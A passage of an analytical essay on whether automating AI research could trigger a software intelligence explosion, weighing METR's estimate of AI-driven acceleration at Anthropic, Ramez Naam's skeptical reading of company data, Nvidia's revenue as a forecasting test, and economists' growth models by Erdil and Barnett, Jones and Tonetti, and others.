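OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is self-reported, and OpenAI's own data suggest that the system is still fairly dependent on people. A human had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

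An independent test from the same summer had worse results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But as Erdil would expect, AI handled the code and failed at the parts of research that are harder to specify.

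### An outside look at Anthropic

The strongest evidence against Erdil's prediction is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

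METR was confident that the company's training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

That is close to what Anthropic had found. Its public risk report of August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A skeptic who cited the August statement as evidence of weak feedback was therefore relying on a very small gap between the estimate and 2. METR's *Review of the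 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If METR is right, algorithmic progress at one leading company has sped up substantially, mostly because of AI, even though AI has not automated much of the economy. Erdil did not say what he would count as substantial, and a doubling is far below the tenfold speed in his forecast. But this is not the order of events he described. AI companies can use a new model in their own research months before anyone else has access to it, while other firms are still deciding how to use the previous one.

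The acceleration came with researchers still in their jobs, however. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own. Erdil and Barnett's claim about *full* automation has therefore not failed, but the assumption that little would happen before then looks doubtful.

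The size of the acceleration is less certain than headlines suggest. Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index gives a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may be where AI has improved most. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

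The public record shows no acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this is because the public sees only released models, and that the acceleration appears when internal models are included. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR did not control the index either, so it was independent only in its judgment of the company's own numbers.

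METR's estimate also bears on the argument about compute. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software. If that is right, and AI alone raised the overall pace to 1.8 times its previous rate, software must have been advancing about 2.6 times as fast as before. Anthropic would then already have passed the 2.5-fold ceiling implied by an elasticity of 0.7 and Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute, even though it still relies on human researchers assisted by AI. At the bottom of METR's range, software would be advancing only about 1.5 times as fast, well under the ceiling. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves open whether Anthropic has been giving its researchers more chips for experiments.

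Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would be consistent with a twofold speed-up for the company. Forethought assumes that doubling the research workforce raises the pace of software progress by 23 percent, and on that assumption a twelvefold workforce raises it 2.1-fold.

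Some people who take the possibility of an explosion seriously had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Others changed their views a lot in response to METR's finding. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are now overreacting.

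METR says it saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It also says that its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that it has no confidence in this conclusion.

### Ramez Naam's reading of the charts

The most widely discussed skeptical analysis of the companies' data is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post by Ramez Naam on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. Naam, a futurist who made early and accurate predictions about solar power and batteries, expects AI to become superhuman in fields like formal mathematics, where it can check its own answers without waiting for people or the physical world, but he argues that research is different.

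Naam's main evidence is an OpenAI chart of how often its agents finished real research tasks without help. They finished 86 percent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of the year, the task length at which the agents succeeded 80 percent of the time was only about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than on average.

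Naam compares this with benchmark results. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80 percent of the time on coding tasks about three hours long. Extrapolating from Epoch's index, Naam estimates about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times the figure from OpenAI's research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a software explosion, implied about eleven hours by July 2026, or 44 times the OpenAI figure. He also points out that in Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the work but completes no tasks autonomously.

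Naam acknowledges that he is comparing different kinds of tasks. The comparison is also difficult because people choose what to give an agent. As the models improve, researchers probably hand over vaguer and more ambitious jobs of the same nominal length, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better. People also step in when it is convenient, whether or not the agent would have failed without them.

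The data also stopped just before OpenAI's researchers began spending much more on AI. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's spending rising from around $150 a day in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that during this period staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The rise shows only that researchers found the new model worth using, though the model presumably did help them.

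In November, Naam published newer figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that from June to October, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents could do at 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap had widened. He also cites data from Google. This evidence partly answers the objection about timing, but not the objection about which tasks people hand over. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released enough detail, so his evidence and METR's come from different companies and could both be correct.

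Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with him. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at, because both reward enormous persistence in finding easy gains. AI went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and he expects similar progress in AI research. The comparison works best for tasks like making code run faster, where a test gives a quick and certain answer. It works less well for deciding which new idea should get a month on a company's chips, since checking that decision takes the whole month.

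### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would go on accelerating if the number of staff and chips stopped growing. In their model, it does so when the product of three numbers is above 1:

r × (percentage rise in research effort per 1 percent rise in AI capability) × (percentage rise in capability per 1 percent rise in software efficiency) > 1

The condition depends on r, the ratio of two growth rates. Suppose a company has had to triple its research effort every year to keep software improving at a steady rate. Once it stops hiring and buying chips, a year's software progress has to produce AI that triples the output of the same people and machines to keep that pace. If the new AI only doubles their output, progress slows down.

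This is why very useful AI can still be too weak. In a METR (2026) survey on AI use, respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, a rise of about half in a year. The Slack polls at Anthropic suggest a doubling within a few months, which would be fast enough, but METR trusts those answers least.

Each point on Epoch's index is estimated to raise research productivity by about 9 percent. A self-sustaining loop needs 15 percent, so the feedback has to become about 1.7 times as strong. Naam thinks it has to become five to ten times as strong. On both estimates, there is no self-sustaining acceleration at present, but a factor of 1.7 might not take long at the rate AI assistance has been improving. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they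 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then stop even without a chip shortage. AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others, and the parts it can't improve will come to account for most of the computation. If two steps each take half the computation and AI nearly eliminates one of them, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect such "growth spurts" mainly where checking results takes few resources, which is also where the companies' reported gains are easiest to measure.

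One of their models distinguishes a narrow AI capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from a broad one, which produces value in the economy. Only the narrow capability contributes to the feedback loop. Ordinary scaling might make AI better than people at optimizing algorithms, while a lack of suitable data keeps it from mastering most other work. The loop could then accelerate long before AI can do most jobs, contrary to what Erdil and Barnett expect, and it might not speed up the wider economy.

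## Broad automation against AI research as the source of growth

Erdil and Barnett's doubts about a software explosion take up only part of their Epoch AI essay, which mainly argues that most of AI's economic value will come from AI doing ordinary work. Leaders of AI companies often point to research instead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about AI curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's impact on scientific progress may surpass everything else. Erdil and Barnett think this view is influential but that nobody has backed it with rigorous economics.

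### What research has contributed to growth

Their evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its causes. From 1988 to 2022, US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Around half of this came from capital deepening, which means more equipment per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that extra labor and capital can't explain, contributed about 0.8 percentage points.

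The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points a year to research financed by private firms. Public research receives only a quarter of the money but probably benefits more people outside the organization that does it. Drawing on work by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, Erdil and Barnett credit it with a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2 points. Research as a whole then adds 0.4 points:

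0.4 / 1.9 = 21 percent of labor productivity growth

They round this to 20 percent and attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

Companies invest roughly $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in research. This five-to-one ratio is consistent with capital deepening accounting for about 50 percent of productivity growth and private research for about 10 percent. But companies invest according to what they themselves earn, so the ratio would be the same if research also brought large benefits to everyone else.

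Erdil and Barnett acknowledge the objection that the accounts miss many of these wider benefits, but answer that TFP varies between countries and periods for too many other reasons for research to explain most of the variation. They also consider the assumption, from an influential 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, that research drives *all* TFP growth. Even then, they say, a 1 percent rise in research spending raises output by only about 0.3 percent, half the effect of a 1 percent rise in labor.

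The 20 percent figure also depends on how growth accounting treats capital. When research makes an economy more productive, people invest part of the extra output, so research causes some of the capital deepening. In the standard growth model, if labor receives 60 percent of income, each point of TFP growth eventually adds 1/0.6, or about 1.7, points to labor productivity growth. Research's 0.4 points then become 0.67, or 35 percent of the total. If research also drives all TFP growth, its share rises to 70 percent. Erdil and Barnett's numbers are therefore consistent with a considerably larger role for research than 20 percent suggests.

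### Where an AI workforce would add most

Erdil and Barnett next compare elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when an input rises 1 percent. The elasticity for labor in the US economy is about 0.6. They think this is probably five times the figure for research, which would put research at about 0.12. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They conclude that AI should go where total wages are highest, which means ordinary work.

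Barnett, who shared the essay on LessWrong in April 2025, defended the same comparison in the comments. A reader had objected that curing diseases and stopping aging would be worth more to most people than anything else. Barnett replied that automating research *alone* would raise output by much less than automating labor broadly, because technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside research. He said he was not ranking such progress below other goods.

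This is probably right if AI workers are plentiful. When they are scarce, the twentyfold difference in spending favors research, because the same number of AI workers adds proportionally much more to research than to the rest of the economy. If the AI workforce were a twentieth the size of the ordinary workforce, using it in ordinary jobs would raise labor by 5 percent and output by about 3 percent. Using it in research would double the research workforce, which would eventually raise output by 9 percent with an elasticity of 0.12 and 23 percent with the 0.3 from Bloom and colleagues.

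The table extends this example to larger AI workforces. Each entry is the factor by which total output rises.

| AI workers relative to today's ordinary workforce | All in ordinary work | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Equal | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 times | 16 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

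If the research elasticity is 0.12, ordinary work becomes a better use of AI workers than research once the AI workforce is about three-quarters the size of the human workforce. With an elasticity of 0.3, the AI workforce would have to be 18 times the size of the human one.

These figures are rough because economists estimate elasticities from small changes, the table treats all research spending as pay for researchers, and the benefits of research take years to arrive. Still, Erdil and Barnett's claim that there is no reason to expect most of AI's value to come from research "at any point in the future" looks too strong. When chips can support only a few million AI workers, as Erdil estimated for the end of 2024, society might well gain more by using them for research than for other work.

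The stronger part of Erdil and Barnett's argument is that companies may not put AI workers into research, because they collect only part of the benefit. A firm renting an AI worker will usually earn more from having it process invoices than from having it make discoveries that competitors can copy.

### The general automation explosion

Erdil and Barnett call their alternative a "general automation explosion". In this scenario, AI gradually learns more kinds of work, mainly because developers keep adding computing power. Companies use it throughout the economy, output rises, and people reinvest the proceeds in chips, data, factories and other capital, which lets them run more AI workers.

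A simple production function shows why this could speed up growth. With K now standing for all capital and L for all labor,

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

If a country today doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 32 percent, since 2^0.4 is 1.32, so each round of investment adds less than the last. If companies can also add workers by building chips that run AI, they can double both inputs, and output doubles too. If learning is also faster in a larger economy, so that A rises along with the inputs, doubling the inputs more than doubles output and growth accelerates. Erdil and Barnett think growth could reach ten times today's rate or more.

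Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale, changing labor markets and public opinion, long before growth becomes explosive. They therefore think it is a mistake to plan for a world in which the public pays little attention to AI until the last moment. They also expect people to lose jobs to AI over years or decades, whereas in a software explosion most human work could become obsolete soon after AI took over its own development.

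They think AI that did all research and nothing else would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That would be more than the 1.9 percent a year by which US labor productivity has been growing.

### Value and speed

A software explosion could still be likely even if most of AI's value comes from ordinary work. Its likelihood depends on how fast AI improves when AI does the research, and how much people will pay for that research does not determine this speed.

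Ho and Whitfill based their estimate on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1.7 billion for salaries and research compute. That is less than 0.002 percent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. A feedback loop inside a company of that size would hardly show up in national accounts at first, but it could still double software efficiency every few weeks if r were high enough and experiments were not a bottleneck. Conversely, AI could earn trillions of dollars doing office work without speeding up the development of the next model.

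The growth accounting also averages over research of every kind, from drug trials to car design, and software may be very different. Epoch's estimates of r were much lower for the US economy as a whole than for software. Erdil and Barnett know this, and they argue against the software loop in a separate part of the essay, on the grounds that experiments need compute. That argument has to be judged separately, whether or not one accepts their account of economic growth.

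Their claim about value could hold even after a software explosion. If one in 2030 produced systems that could do any job, people would mostly use those systems for ordinary work, and that work might account for nearly all the economic gains of the following decade.

The claim about value does support a view about incentives. Erdil and Barnett advise AI companies to build agents that can browse the web and operate office software, because they expect these to earn more than models that help scientists at the level of a Nobel laureate. Companies that follow this advice will have a strong reason to use scarce chips to serve customers instead of running experiments, and doing so would weaken the loop. But revenue from customers also pays for more research chips. An AI company also keeps more of the benefit of its own research than most firms do, since it can hide its methods and use them immediately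 in everything it sells. On balance, these incentives could make a software explosion either more or less likely.

The claim is also consistent with AI spreading through the economy before it transforms research, although the case for that order relies mainly on the separate argument that a researcher's whole job is hard to automate. METR's finding that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic counts against that order.

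### What the accounts leave out

Critics reply that the historical share of growth due to research reflects a shortage of researchers. A scientist takes more than two decades to train, can do perhaps a few hours of hard thinking a day and can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. Computers and laboratory equipment have removed many other obstacles to research, but not these human limits. If these limits held research back, accounts of growth from 1988 to 2022 would be a poor guide to growth without them.

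That is a fair reason not to extrapolate the 20 percent, but it does not show that research is the more valuable use of AI. Ordinary work has similar limits, such as tired managers and a shortage of trained staff, and abundant AI would relieve those too. Research also has diminishing returns, and in the table above it is not the more valuable use even with a workforce thousands of times larger.

A stronger reply is that AI research improves every other use of AI. Suppose there are as many AI workers doing ordinary jobs as there are people in the workforce, and AI researchers then double software efficiency. The same chips can now run twice as many AI workers. In the production function above, total labor rises from two to three times the human workforce, and output increases by about 28 percent. National accounts would probably record much of this as growth in labor or capital services, even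 though a small research team caused it. Dividing the credit between research and automation makes little sense, because neither would have produced the gain alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this interaction with two feedback loops. In one, progress in one field of research helps the others. In the other, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

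This differs from a software intelligence explosion, because other technologies improve and the economy grows at the same time. It supports Erdil and Barnett's view that the wider economic loop matters, but 5 percent is far less than the "much of the economy" that Erdil thinks AI must automate before progress speeds up. The simulation also starts from fully automated software research, which Erdil and Barnett expect to come late. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes abundant intelligence as boosting both other technologies and ordinary production. On this view, broad automation may begin with automated AI research.

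In a middle case, AI researchers would design better chips for existing factories to make, and compute would grow faster without AI having to take over most jobs. Erdil and Barnett's essay deals mainly with two other feedback loops, one without new chips and one that runs through the whole economy. Their arguments against the first apply less directly to the middle case.

Another reader on LessWrong asked whether the essay's thesis meant rejecting the idea of superintelligence. Barnett replied that he expected AI to match or surpass people at essentially everything in the long run, but did not see how this showed that research would be the main source of value. His reply answers the objection, but it does not address the years when AI is good at AI research and still mediocre at much else, which is when a software explosion would have to start.

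### Nvidia's revenue as a test

Erdil's April 2025 essay makes a forecast that can now be compared with results. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so he estimated when it would get there by extrapolating the revenue of Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips. He chose Nvidia because it publishes figures every quarter and sells to technology companies of all kinds.

He first estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Labor receives about 60 percent of US income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion. He then lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

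When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was about $39 billion, or $157 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion would take seven doublings, which he calculated would happen in seven or eight years if revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023, growth had looked more linear, with Nvidia adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue every quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take around 250 years.

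Erdil thought the straight line too pessimistic and the constant percentage rate too optimistic. The revenue of internet companies had doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. He settled on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before, all seven would take about 26 years. His own median for automating remote work was about 20 years. (He reached a similar date by asking when the world could afford enough chips to exceed the computing power of all human brains. With chips continuing to get cheaper, $10 trillion a year would buy that in about 20 years, with some to spare.)

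Nvidia (2025) reported annual growth of 62 percent for the quarter to October 2025, and the rate then climbed above 100 percent.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Annualized revenue added since the previous quarter | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $41 billion | 62% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $44 billion | 73% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $54 billion | 85% |
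| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $58 billion | 106% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $78 billion | 103% |

Nvidia's annualized revenue grew by an average of nearly $50 billion per quarter over the year to July 2026, and by close to $59 billion per quarter over the year to October, according to its latest results. The straight line would have put October's revenue at about $74 billion, but the actual figure was more than 50% higher.

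Revenue is now about $463 billion a year, close to the bottom of the range that Erdil's seven-to-eight-year extrapolation implied for this date. His slowdown path, with a first doubling of one year, would have reached almost the same level, so the growth rate is a better test of which path revenue is following. It would have dropped to about 62 percent by now on the slowdown path, but it is 103 percent.

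At the current rate, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in a little over five years, in early 2032, which is about the same date as in Erdil's extrapolation without a slowdown. If the slowdown he expected began now, with the next doubling taking a year, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in 14 years, around 2040. With a slowdown starting in early 2025, the date was about 2051. Delaying the slowdown by less than two years therefore brings the forecast forward by about a decade, which shows how sensitive this method is to when growth starts to fall.

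Erdil gave full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30 percent chance, and tied that outcome to revenue growing without a slowdown. By his own method, the chance should now be higher. He also wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years. Nvidia's revenue has grown by about 86 percent a year since the start of 2025, slightly below that pace, but it at least doubled in the latest twelve months.

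There are good reasons not to raise the estimate too far. Nvidia's revenue measures what people spend on AI, and they may be spending ahead of what it can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, the company's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and multiyear memory contracts accounted for much of the latest increase. These commitments show Nvidia's confidence in future demand, and would be expensive if demand fell. But sales were also spreading to a wider range of buyers. Revenue from the very large cloud companies rose 71 percent in a year, while data center sales to everyone else nearly tripled.

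The $20 trillion threshold is also debatable, because it is right only if the world would spend as much on Nvidia's chips as it now pays people to do the work. If AI could do the same work for a tenth of the wages, $2 trillion would be enough, and Nvidia would reach that in about two years at the current rate. Erdil's reason for the higher figure is that he expects AI to cost at least as much to run as a person at first.

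Revenue per chip might be a better test. Erdil estimated in 2025 that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip. This figure had not risen since the release of ChatGPT, although models had become far more capable, so all the growth in revenue had come from adding chips. He took this as evidence that AI was not yet much more productive than an average worker for the computing power it used, and said he would not be surprised if revenue per chip fell by 2030. A sharp rise would be harder to explain as a building boom.

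Bond markets give no sign that explosive growth is close. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. These have risen by three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of the rise to investment by the largest cloud companies, now about 2 percent of GDP a year. Growth of 30 percent a year would imply far higher rates, so investors either do not expect it or think it is a long way off. This counts equally against an early general automation explosion and an early software explosion with large economic effects.

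### What the revenue figures mean for a software explosion

Erdil's three arguments against a software explosion do not depend on Nvidia's revenue. People who believe AI progress depends on chips would expect companies to buy a lot of them, but so would people who believe AI will soon be improving its own software, so high spending on chips isn't evidence for one view over the other.

It also does not rule out the event he forecast. If sales double every year, the total value of all chips ever sold also roughly doubles every year, growing by about 26 percent in four months. Even allowing for newer chips that do more per dollar, the stock would probably stay within the twofold limit in his definition during a four-month burst.

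The revenue figures could still affect Erdil's 10 percent estimate indirectly. If AI research is about as hard to automate as remote work, that estimate implies roughly a one in three chance of an explosion once AI can do the research. Someone might raise the chance of automation within ten years from 30 percent to 50 percent because of the past year and a half of revenue growth. If the one in three chance stayed the same, the overall chance of an explosion would rise to about 17 percent, even though Erdil's arguments about the loop itself would be no weaker.

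## Economists on bottlenecks and growth

Most economists, including some who think AI will change the world, also expect growth to rise slowly. They usually argue that the tasks in an economy depend on one another, so slow tasks still done by people limit total output.

Suppose a job has two steps that take an hour each, one after the other. If a machine makes the first step instantaneous, the job still takes an hour. That is only twice as fast as before, and no further improvement to the machine will help.

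Economists call the slow step a weak link. The idea comes from a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies it to radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

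### How much free work is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the most that automating a fixed set of tasks can achieve. If AI could do those tasks in unlimited quantities for nothing, total output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' current share of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1. The two-hour job corresponds to s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, for which the formula gives 2.

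| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country only 1 or 2 percent richer at the two lower elasticities. Even if AI did everything a person can do on a computer, output would rise by 19 to 50 percent. The large gains are at the bottom of the table, which is why Jones says growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

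The formula assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the workers already there, the gain from free cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, began by estimating how much automation had contributed to past growth. In their model, machines or people do each task, depending on which costs less. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each part of the economy and judge how far each was automated at various dates. For US private business, its answers put automation at about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

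They call this measurement "heroic", and the first public version of the paper describes it as the weak link in their results. The rest of the calculation uses official statistics on output, wages and capital.

The calculation suggests that firms gain nothing when they first automate a task, because they switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve several percentage points a year faster than people. In the Jones and Tonetti version of March 2026, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no tasks had been automated after 1950.

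For the forecast, they add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy pays for more research. Automation therefore speeds up the production of ideas as well as goods, although ideas also become harder to find.

In the January version, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually explodes. But output per person in the simulation, which starts in 2020, is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than if growth had continued at its initial rate.

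A simple approximation in the paper shows why the explosion takes so long. If output feeds back on itself with strength Φ, where anything above 1 leads to an explosion, and growth starts at a rate g, the time until output becomes infinite is

1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) = 1 / (0.40 × 0.014) = about 178 years

The January model has a Φ of 1.40, well above the threshold, but it starts from growth of only 1.4 percent a year.

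Jones and Tonetti warned that their numbers would change. In March they lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 and added a second scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| Simulation | Output in 2040, relative to steady growth | Output in 2060, relative to steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| January, automation continues as before | 1.04 | 1.19 |
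| January, with research 25% more productive | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| March, automation continues as before | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| March, whole economy improves like computers | 2.4 | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In slides from May, Jones gives gains of 4 and 15 percent for the scenario based on the past. In the faster scenario, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, compared with nearly 10 percent in the March version.

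### Which assumptions produce the slow growth

The rate at which machines improve and take over tasks makes the largest difference. Both March scenarios use an elasticity of 0.3 and differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people. Increasing that gap from 3.6 to 9.5 percentage points a year raises the gain by 2040 from 3 percent to about 140 percent. The forecast of 4 percent therefore depends largely on AI automating work about as fast as earlier technologies did.

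The faster scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the long-run US rate, so even an economy that eventually followed this path would do so later than the paper projects.

The bottleneck argument also depends on a low elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labor at around 0.4 to 0.7, and argue that it should be no higher than 0.5 between tasks. In the January model, bottlenecks stop holding back growth at an elasticity of about 0.82, before tasks become easy substitutes for one another. The cited studies cover machines that could each do a narrow range of things, and AI that could learn almost any job might be easier to substitute for people.

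The forecast depends much less on whether AI can ever do everything. Jones and Tonetti modeled machines eventually taking over every task, all but a vanishing share, or all but 3 percent. In the scenario based on the past, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

The model's most important assumption for a software explosion is that all ideas belong to a single stock. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. Research in the model also uses a fixed share of the economy's output, as if AI research needed the same mix of tasks as the whole economy. Tasks that slow the economy, such as nursing and electrical work, therefore slow AI research too.

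In the March calibration based on the past, each doubling of cumulative research produces about 1.4 doublings of machine productivity. If machines did all the research and software followed the same pattern, r would be 1.4, enough for a self-sustaining loop. Growth in the forecast stays slow because the machines still depend on human work. The forecast is a serious argument about output, but it provides almost no evidence about r inside an AI company.

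Coey also objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks according to the same fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong incentives to aim research at whatever is holding them back. Coey adds that AI might make research more productive by helping scientists search earlier work and choose better experiments. In the January simulation, a single 25 percent rise in research productivity increases the gain by 2040 from 4 to 22 percent. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

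### Nordhaus and Acemoglu

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, released *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* as a working paper in 2015, and a journal published it in 2021. He asked whether computing could replace other inputs easily enough for growth to keep accelerating, considering the whole economy rather than AI that improves its own software. He looked for signs in economic data, such as a rising share of income going to capital and a growing role for information technology, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

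Jones and Tonetti update two such measures, which point in opposite directions. Capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as expected if machines were replacing people. But the share going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing power became so cheap that its owners earned a smaller share of national income even as its use grew rapidly, which suggests an elasticity below 1. The computer data date from 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centers.

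Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the first figure adds up to less than 1 percent and the second to about 7 percent.

Both estimates concern the use of AI across the economy within a decade. They don't cover what would happen if AI took over its own development, so the gap between them is little evidence about the chance of a software explosion.

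### What economists say in surveys

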